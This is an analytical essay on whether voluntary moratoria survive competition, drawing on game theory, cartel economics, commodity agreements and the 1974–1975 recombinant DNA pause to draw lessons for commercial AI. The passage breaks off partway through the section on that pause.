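# Voluntary moratoria in other fields, whether they survived competition, and what they show for commercial AI

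## What a voluntary moratorium is and why competitors are tempted to leave it

A voluntary moratorium is a declared halt to an activity that the participants could lawfully continue. Scientists have used moratoria to hold off on experiments they thought dangerous, governments to stop testing weapons, and companies to avoid certain kinds of advertising. People now propose them for artificial intelligence, where a few companies compete to build more capable systems. In Roman law, the word meant the emperor's permission to delay paying a debt. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's 1997 paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, found that the Oxford English Dictionary still listed postponed debt as the only meaning.

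"Moratorium" now has a looser meaning than it once did. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) defines it as a "temporary or provisional prohibition" of a specified activity, whoever imposes it. The paper treats the provisional part as essential because it places a moratorium between consent and prohibition. Many so-called moratoria are not really provisional. Cook-Deegan distinguishes real pauses from what he calls "a ban I don't want to call a ban", citing the US Congress's limits on funding for fetal research. Supporters meant those limits to last, and they were temporary only because the laws that contained them expired and came up for renewal.

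### Bans, treaties, funding pauses and delays

A legal ban applies to everyone in a jurisdiction, including people who never agreed to it, and is slow to undo. Cook-Deegan compared two 1990s policies on germ-line therapy, which makes genetic changes that pass to a patient's descendants. Germany made it a crime. In the United States, a committee of the National Institutes of Health said only that it "will not at present entertain proposals" for such work. The committee could change its mind after giving public notice, while the German parliament would have had to amend a statute.

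A state's moratorium is weaker than a treaty. It is a political obligation rather than a legal one, it binds only the state that declares it, and that state can revoke it at any time. Simon Cleobury explains these limits in *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?* (2024), a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. He also believes that most states treat a moratorium much as they would a legal duty, though he gives no count.

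In a funding pause, a funder refuses to pay for an activity, which binds grant holders but leaves the activity legal for everyone else. For most of the two decades before 1997, the US government would not fund research on in vitro fertilisation, so the work moved to private centres funded by clinical fees and donations. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the refusal had deprived the government of its most direct means of influencing the field. Cook-Deegan thinks such a pause is useless for stopping an activity altogether.

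A company's private delay is not a moratorium. A firm that postpones a product because it isn't ready has promised nothing, so its rivals can't rely on the delay and nobody can accuse it of a breach when it resumes work. A firm that publicly halts the work and states its conditions for restarting has declared a moratorium, even if no other firm joins. The declaration can affect what a pause achieves. European Union governments held up approvals of genetically modified crops for years before April 2004, while the official position was that no moratorium had ever existed. Herzog and Parson think this denial is one reason the delay did so little to settle the dispute about risks, since nobody had acknowledged it as a pause for studying them.

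### The parts of a moratorium

Every moratorium has to define the activity it stops, which can be surprisingly hard. Herzog and Parson collected eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate. All of them covered large-scale deployment, but the strictest also ruled out even the smallest outdoor experiments. A broad definition may stop the research that would show how bad the danger is, while a narrow one may leave a substitute, a permitted activity that supplies much of the benefit of the forbidden one. Substitutes can undermine a moratorium, but they also make it easier to bear.

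A moratorium has members, who agree to stop an activity, and outsiders, who could do it but never joined. For example, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have each declared a moratorium on producing fissile material (uranium and plutonium) for nuclear weapons. China, India and Pakistan have not, and Cleobury notes that the four declarations have failed to persuade them.

Members also need verification, a way to tell whether the others are keeping the agreement. Cleobury argues that others would detect a nuclear or anti-satellite test, but that a state could secretly prepare for one while its moratorium was still in force. A moratorium on producing fissile material is harder to verify, because even the production itself is hard for outside observers to rule out.

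When a member breaks a moratorium, a group that binds only itself often has nothing stronger than moral pressure to respond with, according to Herzog and Parson. If the activity needs a gatekeeper's consent in practice, such as that of a funder, journal, broadcaster or buyer, the gatekeeper can withhold it from the offender. The other members can also resume the activity. When each party's restraint depends on everyone else's in this way, the arrangement rests on reciprocity.

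The last part is the exit condition, the date, event or finding that is supposed to end the halt. Herzog and Parson's examples include a ten-year term, a rise in global temperature beyond 2.5 degrees, and a majority vote at an annual meeting. The length of a halt affects how tempting it is to leave. Looking back on the limits that biologists accepted in the 1970s, Cook-Deegan distinguished asking racing drivers "to hold position for a few laps under the caution flag" from permanently limiting the engine's speed. He suspected that more burdensome rules, or rules with weaker scientific support, would have led to more breaches.

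### Two kinds of temptation

Suppose companies A and B have agreed to stop work on a product that is profitable but dangerous. Each can either keep refraining or resume work. In the table, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for the basic result.

| | B refrains | B resumes |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
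| A resumes | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B refrains, A gets 4 by refraining and 6 by resuming. If B resumes, A gets 0 by refraining and 1 by resuming. Whatever B does, A does better by resuming, and the same is true for B. So both resume and get 1 each, instead of the 4 each had under the agreement. This game is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry traces it to early 1950, when Flood and Dresher persuaded a couple of colleagues to play a game of this form a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prison sentences. Resuming while others still refrain is called defection, and in this game each player has a reason to defect even if it sincerely wants the moratorium to succeed.

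The company that resumes alone could instead get 2 rather than 6, with the other payoffs unchanged. It might get less because it would take all the blame for an accident, or because it only ever wanted the product to avoid coming second.

| | B refrains | B resumes |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| A resumes | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is an assurance game, or stag hunt. The payoffs come from *The Stag Hunt*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for a hare each. A now prefers to refrain if B refrains (4 against 2) and to resume if B resumes (1 against 0). Mutual restraint and mutual resumption are both stable, and which one the companies reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Sen's (1967) article on how much a society should save, *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, compared the two situations,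 calling them the "isolation paradox" and the "assurance problem".

The remedies differ because A's expected payoffs differ between the two games. Suppose A believes that B will keep the agreement with probability p. In the assurance game, A expects 4p from refraining and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from resuming, so refraining is better whenever p is above 1/3. Credible information can therefore be enough to keep A in the agreement, if inspections or open records convince A that B will probably comply. In the prisoner's dilemma, A expects 4p from refraining and 6p + (1 − p), or 1 + 5p, from resuming, so resuming is better for every possible p. Evidence that B will comply even slightly strengthens A's incentive to resume, because resuming gains A 2 points if B keeps the agreement and only 1 if B breaks it.

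For a moratorium to hold in a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs therefore need to change. If a funder or a large customer imposes a penalty that lowers the payoff of any company that resumes by more than 2, refraining becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. If the penalty applies only to a company that resumes alone, the result is an assurance game, and the members still need information about one another. Repetition can also change the incentives because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a player can reward or punish earlier moves. This works only if the players give enough weight to future gains, a weight measured by the discount factor.

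Assurance is harder with more members, so a large moratorium can collapse even if no member wanted to cheat. Suppose A has ten rivals instead of one, a single defection spoils the halt for everyone who keeps to it, and A thinks each rival will hold independently with the same probability. With the payoffs above, that probability has to be about 90% before refraining is the better choice for A, compared with 33% for a single rival.

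Whether members of a moratorium are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends mostly on what each would gain by resuming alone. This can differ between members and change over time as research gets closer to market. A company close to selling a product may be in a prisoner's dilemma, while a university laboratory in the same agreement may only want to know that others are holding back. Some competitors are in neither game, because they would prefer an open race even to a halt that everyone kept. They have no reason to join and will probably stay out.

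Herzog and Parson allow for both kinds of remedy. In their account, a voluntary moratorium works partly by coordinating choices and partly by putting pressure on reluctant members, and funders or regulators can add incentives or enforceable rules. They also note that practitioners who doubt the danger may join anyway to avoid heavier restrictions from outside. In that case, the threat that lawmakers will step in if restraint fails is already changing practitioners' incentives.

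Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes held that states mostly keep their international agreements, and that breaches usually come from vague wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances. They recommended more transparency, practical help and better ways of settling disputes, and saw little use for punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that this record of compliance came largely from agreements that required little of states. They argued that where states can gain by exploiting one another, deeper cooperation needs stronger enforcement. The Chayes remedies fit an assurance game well but look much less adequate in a prisoner's dilemma, so it seems a mistake to pick a remedy before working out what a lone defector would gain.

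### Four ways a moratorium can end

According to Herzog and Parson, a moratorium may be followed by a prohibition, a return to the activity, or a return under controls. Those are outcomes for the activity, but the four possible outcomes for the agreement itself are more useful for judging whether restraint survived competition.

- It ended on its own terms. The exit condition arrived while the members were still refraining.
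- Binding rules replaced it. A law, a treaty or enforceable conditions on funding took over, whether they prohibited the activity or let it resume under control. The moratorium on dumping low-level radioactive waste at sea went this way when it hardened into a full prohibition.
- An outsider bypassed it, by doing the forbidden thing on a scale that defeated the purpose while the members still held back.
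- Its members abandoned it, openly or in secret, before the exit condition arrived.

The last two can overlap, because members often follow soon after an outsider goes ahead. If the outsider went first, "bypassed" is the better description, since the weakness was in the moratorium's membership. A moratorium still in force has no outcome yet.

### Why a long life proves little

Age is not a reliable fifth measure of a moratorium's strength, because one that has lasted thirty years may have required little of its participants. Downs and colleagues illustrate the problem with an analogy. A school board member counts the mistakes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She hasn't considered that the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. States likewise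 choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating promises they expect to break.

They propose correcting for this by measuring the depth of cooperation, which is the difference between what an agreement requires and what the parties would have done without it. Nobody can observe what the parties would have done, so they propose an estimate based on the parties' behavior at signing, or on the trend before then. Depth matters because deeper agreements are more tempting to break. In their worked example, two states start with tariffs of 100%. Threatening to suspend the treaty for two periods is enough to protect a cut of 5%, but even threatening to end it permanently can't protect a cut of more than about 37%.

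American policy on germ-line therapy had the same weakness as evidence. The committee at the National Institutes of Health refused to consider proposals for about ten years, but most of that period did not test the policy, because nobody could yet have done the work safely in humans or given a good clinical reason to try. Then in 1995 Donald Rubinstein and colleagues proposed a way for women with mitochondrial disease, which passes from mother to child, to have healthy children of their own. By 1997 Cook-Deegan was reporting, at second hand, that a pregnancy using this technique or a similar one was under way at a private institution.

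Cleobury, by contrast, argues that a moratorium becomes more valuable the longer states keep it, and that decades without nuclear tests have created a norm that makes a return to testing politically damaging. He may well be right about testing, but a long record supports his argument only if some members had a reason to test and held back. To judge whether members of a moratorium held back, it helps to know what they were doing just before the halt, whether capable outsiders carried on, and whether anyone spent money to stay ready to resume. The answers differ a good deal across the cases ahead: the gene-splicing pause of 1974–1975, the pauses since 2012 in experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, the condemnation of heritable genome editing, restraint over mirror-image bacteria, the nuclear test moratoria, American distillers' avoidance of broadcast advertising, and the Amazon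 soy moratorium.

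## Why agreements to limit output break down

Companies in a prisoner's dilemma can still keep a moratorium if they expect to face the same choice again and care enough about the later rounds. Economists have worked out how much is enough mainly by studying cartels, groups of rival producers that agree to limit output or fix prices. Hundreds of cartels are on record, but only a handful of scientific moratoria. Courts would not enforce most cartel agreements, so the members had to enforce them themselves.

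### How much the future has to count

Suppose each member earns R per period while everyone restrains output, D in a period when it alone defects, and C per period once everyone competes, where D > R > C. Suppose also that the others notice a defection after one period and then compete forever.

A member that keeps the agreement earns R in every period. If its discount factor is δ, that income is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A member that defects earns D once and C in every later period, which is worth D + δC/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as defecting when

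R/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δC/(1 − δ)

and this rearranges to

δ ≥ (D − R)/(D − C).

The numerator is what a defector gains in the period when it cheats. The denominator is that gain plus what it loses in each later period. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, R was 4, D was 6 and C was 1, so the threshold is 2/5. Two companies that could not keep a one-off moratorium could keep a repeated one if each valued a gain next period at least 40% as much as the same gain now.

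Suppose two firms in a cartel each choose how much to produce, the market price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs are zero. Their combined profit is highest when they produce 6 units in total. Each then produces 3, sells at a price of 6 and earns 18. If they compete, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one firm keeps to 3 units and the other defects, the defector's best output is 4.5, which lowers the price to 4.5 and earns it 20.25. The threshold is therefore (20.25 − 18)/(20.25 − 16), or about 0.53.

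With n firms, R is 36/n, D is 9(n+1)²/n² and C is 144/(n+1)². Put into the condition, these simplify to

δ ≥ (n+1)²/((n+1)² + 4n),

and the same formula holds for any straight-line demand curve if the firms have equal, constant unit costs.

| Firms | Profit under the agreement (R) | Profit from defecting alone (D) | Profit under competition (C) | Lowest discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.00 | 20.25 | 16.00 | 0.53 |
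| 5 | 7.20 | 12.96 | 4.00 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 3.60 | 10.89 | 1.19 | 0.75 |

Breaking an agreement to limit output raises a firm's profit by an eighth when there are two firms and triples it when there are ten. The gain is larger with ten because the other firms bear most of the loss when the extra output lowers the price.

With three or more firms, the threshold is higher when a defector can take the whole market. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) presents a version of the game in which firms compete on price and a defector does this for one period before competition drives profits to zero. The threshold for n firms is then 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten.

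An interest rate of 10% a year corresponds to a yearly discount factor of about 0.9, so the thresholds in the table look easy to meet if members notice cheating within a year, but often they won't. If a defector earns D for k periods before anyone responds, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (D − R)/(D − C). For two firms, the lowest discount factor that sustains the agreement rises from 0.53 to 0.73 if the response takes two periods, and to 0.85 if it takes four. For ten firms and four periods it is 0.93, so a firm that discounts at 10% a year would fall short if each period lasted a year.

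Members also have less reason to keep to an agreement if the contest between them might end. If it has a probability h of ending each period, perhaps because a new product makes the old one worthless, next period's gain counts for only δ(1 − h) of its value, where δ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 20% chance of an ending, the effective discount factor is 0.72, which is just too low to sustain an agreement between two firms when cheating is profitable for two periods. The arithmetic is the same if only the agreement might end, for reasons outside the members' control, so widespread doubt about whether an agreement will survive gives members a reason to leave it.

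Meeting the condition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because competing forever is also stable. The firms still have to agree on one of many possible agreements and divide the output, which is harder when their costs differ. The formula leaves out these difficulties by assuming identical firms and equal shares.

### When members cannot see who cheated

The American economist George Stigler thought secrecy would usually defeat a cartel. In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), he considered a seller who secretly offers one customer a discount. Its rivals see only that a customer has left, and customers leave for many reasons. A firm can therefore cheat a little for a long time before the evidence against it becomes convincing. Stigler thought fixed market shares were probably the best protection, because a firm can't gain much from secret discounts if its share of sales isn't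 allowed to grow. He also expected large buyers to be dangerous to a cartel, since a single hidden discount to one of them could bring in a lot of business.

Edward Green and Robert Porter argued in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) that a price war might help a cartel survive, whereas Stigler thought it meant the cartel had failed. In their model, each firm knows its own output and the market price but can't see what the others produce. The price can fall because someone cheated or because demand was weak. The firms agree in advance on a trigger price. Whenever the price drops below it, they all compete for a set number of periods and then go back to limiting output.

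Suppose the two firms from the earlier example have a discount factor of 0.9, and weak demand triggers a price war in 10% of periods even when neither firm cheats. If the price war is permanent, cheating is unprofitable only if it raises the chance of a war from 10% to at least about 34%. Without false alarms, a 12.5% chance of being caught would be enough to deter cheating. A five-period price war does less damage when it starts by mistake, but it is also a weaker threat, so cheating would have to raise the chance of a war to about 52%.

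In this model, no firm cheats in equilibrium, but price wars still happen. Every firm can work out that weak demand must have caused the low price, but they have to start a price war anyway, because the threat of one wouldn't deter cheating if they dropped it whenever they believed no one had cheated. Members also have a strong reason to pay for verification, because better information means fewer price wars set off by weak demand.

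The two theories are hard to tell apart from prices alone. American railroads in the late nineteenth century repeatedly formed a cartel, the Joint Executive Committee, and repeatedly fell into price wars. Porter and others treated the wars as punishments within a continuing agreement, while the economist Paul MacAvoy thought the agreements had failed because nobody could stop the cheating. Levenstein and Suslow, who compared many such histories, mostly agree with MacAvoy about price wars. They think that the threat of a price war can support a cartel but that an actual one is rarely a sign of success.

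Sugar refiners in the United States found a less damaging way to deal with suspected cheating. Their trade association, the Sugar Institute, met weekly, closed loopholes as members found them, and heard the defences of firms accused of cheating. Some firms still cheated, but outside the South the others ignored or matched the violations without abandoning the agreement.

### How long cartels last

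Cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's survey lasted about five years on average, but many collapsed within a year, a large group lasted between five and ten years, and a few lasted for decades. In their own sample of 42 international cartels prosecuted in the 1990s, many lasted only one year and about twice as many lasted between four and six.

The survey draws on very different samples, including 54 international cartels from 1888 to 1984, with an average life of 7.3 years, and US price-fixing prosecutions from 1950 to 1969, with an average of 7.5. Japanese export cartels lasted ten years on average, but they had their government's active support. The lowest average, 3.7 years, comes from agreements made between the world wars, and it covers only the 28 that ended before the Second World War. Including all 71 agreements more than doubles that average, to 8.3 years.

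Levenstein and Suslow also compared 19 industries that historians and economists had studied closely. These industries had 50 separate periods of cooperation in total. Just over a third of those periods ended because outsiders entered the market, about a quarter because members disagreed over how to revise prices or shares when conditions changed, and three because of cheating.

That result is surprising given the theory, but it needs qualifying. Internal conflict had a bigger role in the larger statistical studies, accounting for between 24% and 59% of breakdowns, but those studies did not separate cheating from honest disagreement. Only the case studies allow that distinction, and they are the least representative sample because researchers tend to pick industries with a long or eventful history and surviving records. I still expect the basic finding to hold, because a cartel that can't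 control cheating at all will rarely last long enough to face other problems.

New entrants can break an agreement even when no member cheats. The higher the members push the price, the more an outsider can earn by ignoring the agreement. Makers of vitamin B6 fixed prices in the early 1990s, while Chinese producers increased their share of the world market from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993. By 1994 the members had concluded that their agreement was no longer viable.

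Some industries got better at cooperating. Swedish brewers spent a decade on largely unsuccessful negotiations before forming a cartel with stronger controls in 1894. Its successor, formed in 1906, lasted fifty years. Copper cartels also tended to last longer with each attempt, though sugar cartels showed no clear pattern.

### What predicted collapse

The survey compares cartels that differed in many ways at once. In a later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), Levenstein and Suslow tried to separate the causes of breakup with a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a cartel operating at the start of a year will break up during it. They used 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990, which lasted 8.1 years on average. Investigations that did not begin with a member's confession ended 49 of them. The model treats the other 32 as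 natural deaths, including six cartels that ended mainly through cheating, seven that lost out to growing competition from non-members, and 17 in which a member confessed to the authorities in exchange for leniency.

A cartel that ended in a confession can be counted as having broken down on its own, because firms chose carefully which cartels to confess to. The chemical company Rhône-Poulenc told the authorities about its cartel in methionine, an animal feed additive, which had stopped having much effect on prices because Monsanto refused to join. It said nothing about another cartel, in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the entire world market.

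A third of the cartels had a compensation scheme, which usually required a firm that sold more than its quota to buy from one that had sold less. At any given age, these cartels had about one seventh the risk of natural death of the others (a hazard ratio of 0.14). Cartels that made active use of a trade association also had a lower risk (a ratio of 0.22). Nearly every cartel threatened to retaliate against cheats, but only 19% did, and those had about four times the risk of natural death (a ratio of 4.11). This last estimate is less secure than the one for compensation, because it ranges from about 2.5 to 3.6 in most other versions of the model and in one of them could easily be due to chance.

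These findings don't prove that compensation helps cartels last or that punishment breaks them up. Firms that trust each other enough to agree on compensation might have kept their cartel going anyway, and firms that retaliate are often already fighting over the terms. The study also recorded whether a cartel had ever used each practice, and cartels that survive longer have more time to adopt one. This probably makes compensation look more effective than it is. It should do the same for punishment, though, so the poor record of cartels that punished is more convincing than it first appears.

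How much firms valued future profits (their discount factor) did affect whether cartels lasted. A cartel was more than three times as likely to break up on its own in a year when one of its members didn't earn enough to cover its interest payments. A firm near bankruptcy can't wait for next year's profits and has little to fear from a later price war. General interest rates, which affect how all firms value future profits, had no detectable effect, so the weakest member's patience seems to have mattered more.

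The evidence for some of the theory's other predictions was weaker. In the worked example, a ten-firm cartel was much more fragile than a two-firm one, but the number of members had no significant effect in the hazard model. One older American study found that cartels with more than ten members lasted longer. This doesn't refute the formula, because large groups tend to form cartels only where a trade association or government does much of the organising, so the large cartels on record are probably unusually well organised. There was also no clear evidence for Stigler's worry about large buyers. In the Dutch market for bitumen, used to surface roads, the big construction companies helped the suppliers fix prices and received larger rebates than their smaller competitors.

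All 81 cartels had been caught, so they may have differed from cartels that were never discovered. Levenstein and Suslow suspected that their average duration was too high, because a cartel that collapses within months may never attract attention. Other economists had guessed the opposite, reasoning that a cartel that escaped the authorities would last longer. Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?*, showed that neither conclusion necessarily follows. If every cartel faces the same yearly chances of collapse and discovery, the discovered cartels are representative of the rest, even though discovery cuts their lives short. If the chances differ between cartels, the average can be too high or too low. When they combined their model with data on discovered cartels, they found that the bias was modest.

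By one estimate, a cartel has about a 17% chance each year of collapsing, being discovered, or both, which implies an average life of roughly six years. This risk also makes restraint harder to sustain, because firms put less weight on future profits that depend on the agreement. A firm with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 that expects a 17% chance of losing the agreement each year has an effective discount factor of about 0.75, roughly the minimum that ten firms need in the worked example.

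### Three agreements between governments

Levenstein and Suslow left out state-run cartels because governments want political influence and stable economies as well as profit. The best-known agreements to limit commodity output are state-run, and three of them ended or lost a major member in different ways.

Tin producers had tried to cooperate before the war. The survey lists three tin cartels that began between 1929 and 1935 and lasted two or three years each. The later International Tin Council was more ambitious. It included consuming countries as well as producers, and it defended the price by limiting its producing members' exports and by running a buffer stock, whose manager bought tin when the price was low and sold when it was high.

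By the early 1980s the International Tin Council was keeping the price of tin high enough to attract producers outside the agreement. Brazil, which had not joined, multiplied its output several times between 1980 and 1985. Can makers were also switching to aluminium, which the agreement did not cover. Some tin was smuggled out of member countries, but the larger problem was that outsiders filled the gap when members cut their exports. The council's buffer stock manager kept buying tin to hold the price up, increasingly with borrowed money. On 24 October 1985 he told the London Metal Exchange that he could no longer meet his commitments, and the exchange stopped trading tin. The council owed roughly £900 million, and the price fell by about half over the following months.

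The buffer stock had made the council look stronger than it was. Without it, the price would have fallen gradually as Brazil expanded production, and members would have had an earlier warning that their output limits were no longer working.

The International Coffee Agreement, which began in 1962, dealt better with outsiders because importing countries helped enforce the producing countries' export quotas. Importing members accepted coffee only with certificates showing that it fell within a quota, and they limited purchases from countries outside the agreement. The importers, above all the United States, therefore controlled access to their markets. They accepted higher prices partly because Washington feared that a collapse in coffee incomes would help communist movements in Latin America.

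The International Coffee Agreement's export quotas failed because the members couldn't agree on how to revise them. Drinkers had come to prefer the milder coffees grown in Central America, and the countries there wanted larger quotas. Brazil refused to reduce its share, which was about 30% of the total. The agreement also let exporters sell surplus coffee to countries that hadn't joined, sometimes at around half the price, which annoyed the importers who paid full price. In July 1989, with the agreement close to expiry and no prospect of agreeing on new quotas, the members suspended the existing ones. Prices fell by roughly 40 to 50% within a few months. A new agreement in 1994 had no quotas.

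The agreement broke down less because of cheating than because Brazil and the Central American producers each held out for a division of the quotas that the other would not accept. Both sides would probably have been better off with some set of quotas than with none. The end of the Cold War also removed much of the American reason for paying more.

A member may leave an agreement to limit output when its capacity outgrows its share. The United Arab Emirates left OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, on 1 May 2026 after 59 years as a member. It also left OPEC+, the wider group that includes Russia. Halabi, Itayim and Calik reported for the energy news service Argus that the country claimed capacity of 4.85 million barrels a day, while its production target for March had been 3.41 million. That target would have left about 30% of the claimed capacity idle.

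The gap had been growing for years. According to Flowers, Gelder and colleagues, in *UAE's exit rattles OPEC's grip on the oil market*, the UAE had less than 4 million barrels a day of capacity in 2020 and was investing heavily to reach 5 million by 2027. It pushed for a higher quota in 2021, and the talks stalled. The eventual compromise raised the baseline used to calculate its quota from 3.17 million to 3.5 million barrels a day. In the repeated game, each new well raised what the UAE could earn by defecting (D), while its reward for staying (R) rose more slowly. The country could also balance its budget at a lower oil price than most other members, so it had less to fear from a price war. Political disputes with Saudi Arabia had also been growing, and nobody outside the two governments can say how much quotas contributed to the decision.

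The quota was not limiting the UAE's production when it left. War with Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz, and the country pumped only 1.90 million barrels a day in March, far below its quota. The timing was convenient because other members had little spare capacity to flood the market in retaliation, and the departure could not move prices much while so much Gulf oil was stuck behind the strait.

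By September the UAE was producing 3.917 million barrels a day, 470,000 more than its old quota would have allowed, according to OPEC figures in MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC*. The state oil company disputes the data. An analyst at Rystad Energy thought leaving OPEC had clearly helped, while another at Energy Aspects gave more credit to the country's willingness to take risks in restarting its exports. Most of the other Gulf producers were still below their quotas in September, so they have not yet faced the usual test of whether to match a rival's extra output or absorb it.

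OPEC+ has so far survived the departure of the UAE, which accounted for about 14% of OPEC's capacity, but the smaller group still faces the same argument over quotas. The remaining members are reviewing everyone's capacity to set quotas for 2027, and Mint's *OPEC+ approves 188,000 bpd oil output hike for September amid supply disruptions* (2026) reports that Iraq and others want more. The seven core members have promised to compensate for everything they have overproduced since January 2024, as Rigzone's *OPEC+ 7 Decide to Boost Production Quota* (2026) reports. But that promise is now harder for outsiders to check, because OPEC stopped publishing the compensation plan in July, according to a Russian agency report, ПРАЙМ's *Нефтедобыча ОПЕК+ в сентябре выросла на 0,9 миллиона баррелей в сутки* (2026).

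### Where a safety moratorium differs from a cartel

Cartel members profit from joint restraint because limiting output raises the price, so R is larger than C even without the threat of punishment. A safety moratorium offers no such profit. Its members give up something that might have earned them money in order to prevent an accident that would mostly harm other people.

In the earlier example, two firms each earn 16 under competition, and either can earn 20.25 by defecting alone. If a joint halt leaves each with 15, the threshold discount factor rises to 5.25/4.25, or about 1.24. No discount factor can be that high, because the firms would rather compete forever than halt together. But if each firm also puts a value of 3 per period on the accident that a joint halt prevents, the halt is worth 18 to each of them and the threshold falls back to 0.53. So it makes sense to ask first, of any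 proposed halt (including one among AI companies), whether each member would prefer everyone stopping to everyone carrying on. If the answer depends on how seriously a firm takes the danger, new evidence about the danger can hold the agreement together or break it, even when the market hasn't changed.

Outsiders also affect cartels and safety moratoria differently. A cartel attracts outsiders by raising the price, as the tin producers found, but it can still work with quite a few of them. OPEC could influence the oil price while producing only about a third of the world's crude. That was its share before the UAE left, according to the US Energy Information Administration, as cited in Times of Oman's *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026). A safety moratorium doesn't necessarily raise outsiders' profits, but a single outsider can make it fail if one careless laboratory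 is enough to cause the accident.

Compensation is also harder to arrange for a safety moratorium than for a cartel. Cartel members can compensate each other out of the extra profit that restraint brings, and this was the practice most strongly associated with survival in the hazard model. Firms that halt for safety have no such profit to share, so the money would have to come from a government, a funder or the firms' other business. Rivals who paid each other to stay out of a market could also be accused of running a cartel, whatever their motives. The Amazon soy moratorium has already faced that accusation.

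## Agreement among a few laboratories in the recombinant DNA pause of 1974–1975

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. In the early 1970s they learned to splice a gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside bacteria, and to put the plasmid into *Escherichia coli*, a common laboratory bacterium. *E. coli* also lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, so some biologists feared that an escaped strain could spread antibiotic resistance, a toxin or a cancer-causing gene. Their pause of 1974–1975 is the moratorium biomedical researchers tend to think of first, according to Cook-Deegan.

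### An earlier halt by one laboratory

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had already voluntarily called off one such experiment. In 1971 he and his student Janet Mertz planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher who heard Mertz describe the plan at a summer course, urged them to drop it, and they did.

*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes what Berg's group lost as a result. In 1972 Mertz found a much easier way to join pieces of DNA. She used it to make an SV40 hybrid, then sterilised the hybrid instead of putting it into bacteria. Stanley Cohen, whose Stanford laboratory was down the hall, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) applied the technique to bacterial DNA. By March 1973 they had cloned spliced genes by getting bacteria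 to copy them. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then worked with them to clone frog DNA. Berg learned of the experiment only after it had succeeded, and was upset that his group had lost the credit for being first.

Cohen and Boyer hadn't broken any promise, and they were using DNA that seemed less dangerous than a tumour virus. But Berg's group had fallen behind others in the field because of its caution. Cohen (2013), in *DNA cloning*, adds that the SV40 hybrid might never have worked, because the splice disrupted a gene that the plasmid needed to copy itself in bacteria, though nobody knew that in 1971.

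### The Berg letter

Boyer described the new results at a conference in June 1973, and the audience asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg, who soon began getting calls from scientists who wanted the materials. In Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a magazine history of the episode, he recalls that callers would describe "some kind of horror experiment" without having thought about the risks. Time's *Doomsday* reported that some of the scientists requesting plasmids planned the same kind of tumour-virus work that Berg had given up.

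Berg's committee met in April 1974 and published its recommendations on 26 July in a letter with eleven signatures, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). Most of the original members were experts on tumour viruses. When their discussion widened to antibiotic resistance, they brought in Cohen, Boyer and two Stanford biochemists, David Hogness and Ronald Davis. All four signed, so the agreement included the people who had overtaken Berg.

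The letter asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. The first was making plasmids that would give bacteria a toxin or a form of antibiotic resistance they did not already have, including new combinations of resistance. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses, whether or not they caused cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that could copy itself. The letter advised scientists only to weigh carefully any plans for a third type, which put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria.

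The halt was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. That could have taken decades, and the letter did not define "better" or "adequate". But the letter also called for an international meeting early in 1975, so everyone knew when to expect a decision. James Watson, one of the signatories, suggested the meeting partly to keep the delay short.

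The signatories admitted that they had few data on the hazards and that the halt would delay or possibly prevent some worthwhile experiments. They included no penalty for breaking the halt and no way to check compliance.

### How the pause worked

According to Cohen, virtually any laboratory with modest genetic and biochemical capabilities could use the method, so breaking the pause did not require rare skills. But the work was new, few groups were doing it yet, and the leading ones knew one another well. Four of the eleven signatories worked at Stanford, and a fifth, Boyer, worked less than an hour away.

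Laboratories also depended on one another for materials. Boyer's group was a major source of EcoRI, the enzyme that cut the DNA, and Cohen's group supplied pSC101, the plasmid that carried it into bacteria. Requests for these materials gave the suppliers some idea of what other groups were planning, although a laboratory that already had them didn't need to ask again.

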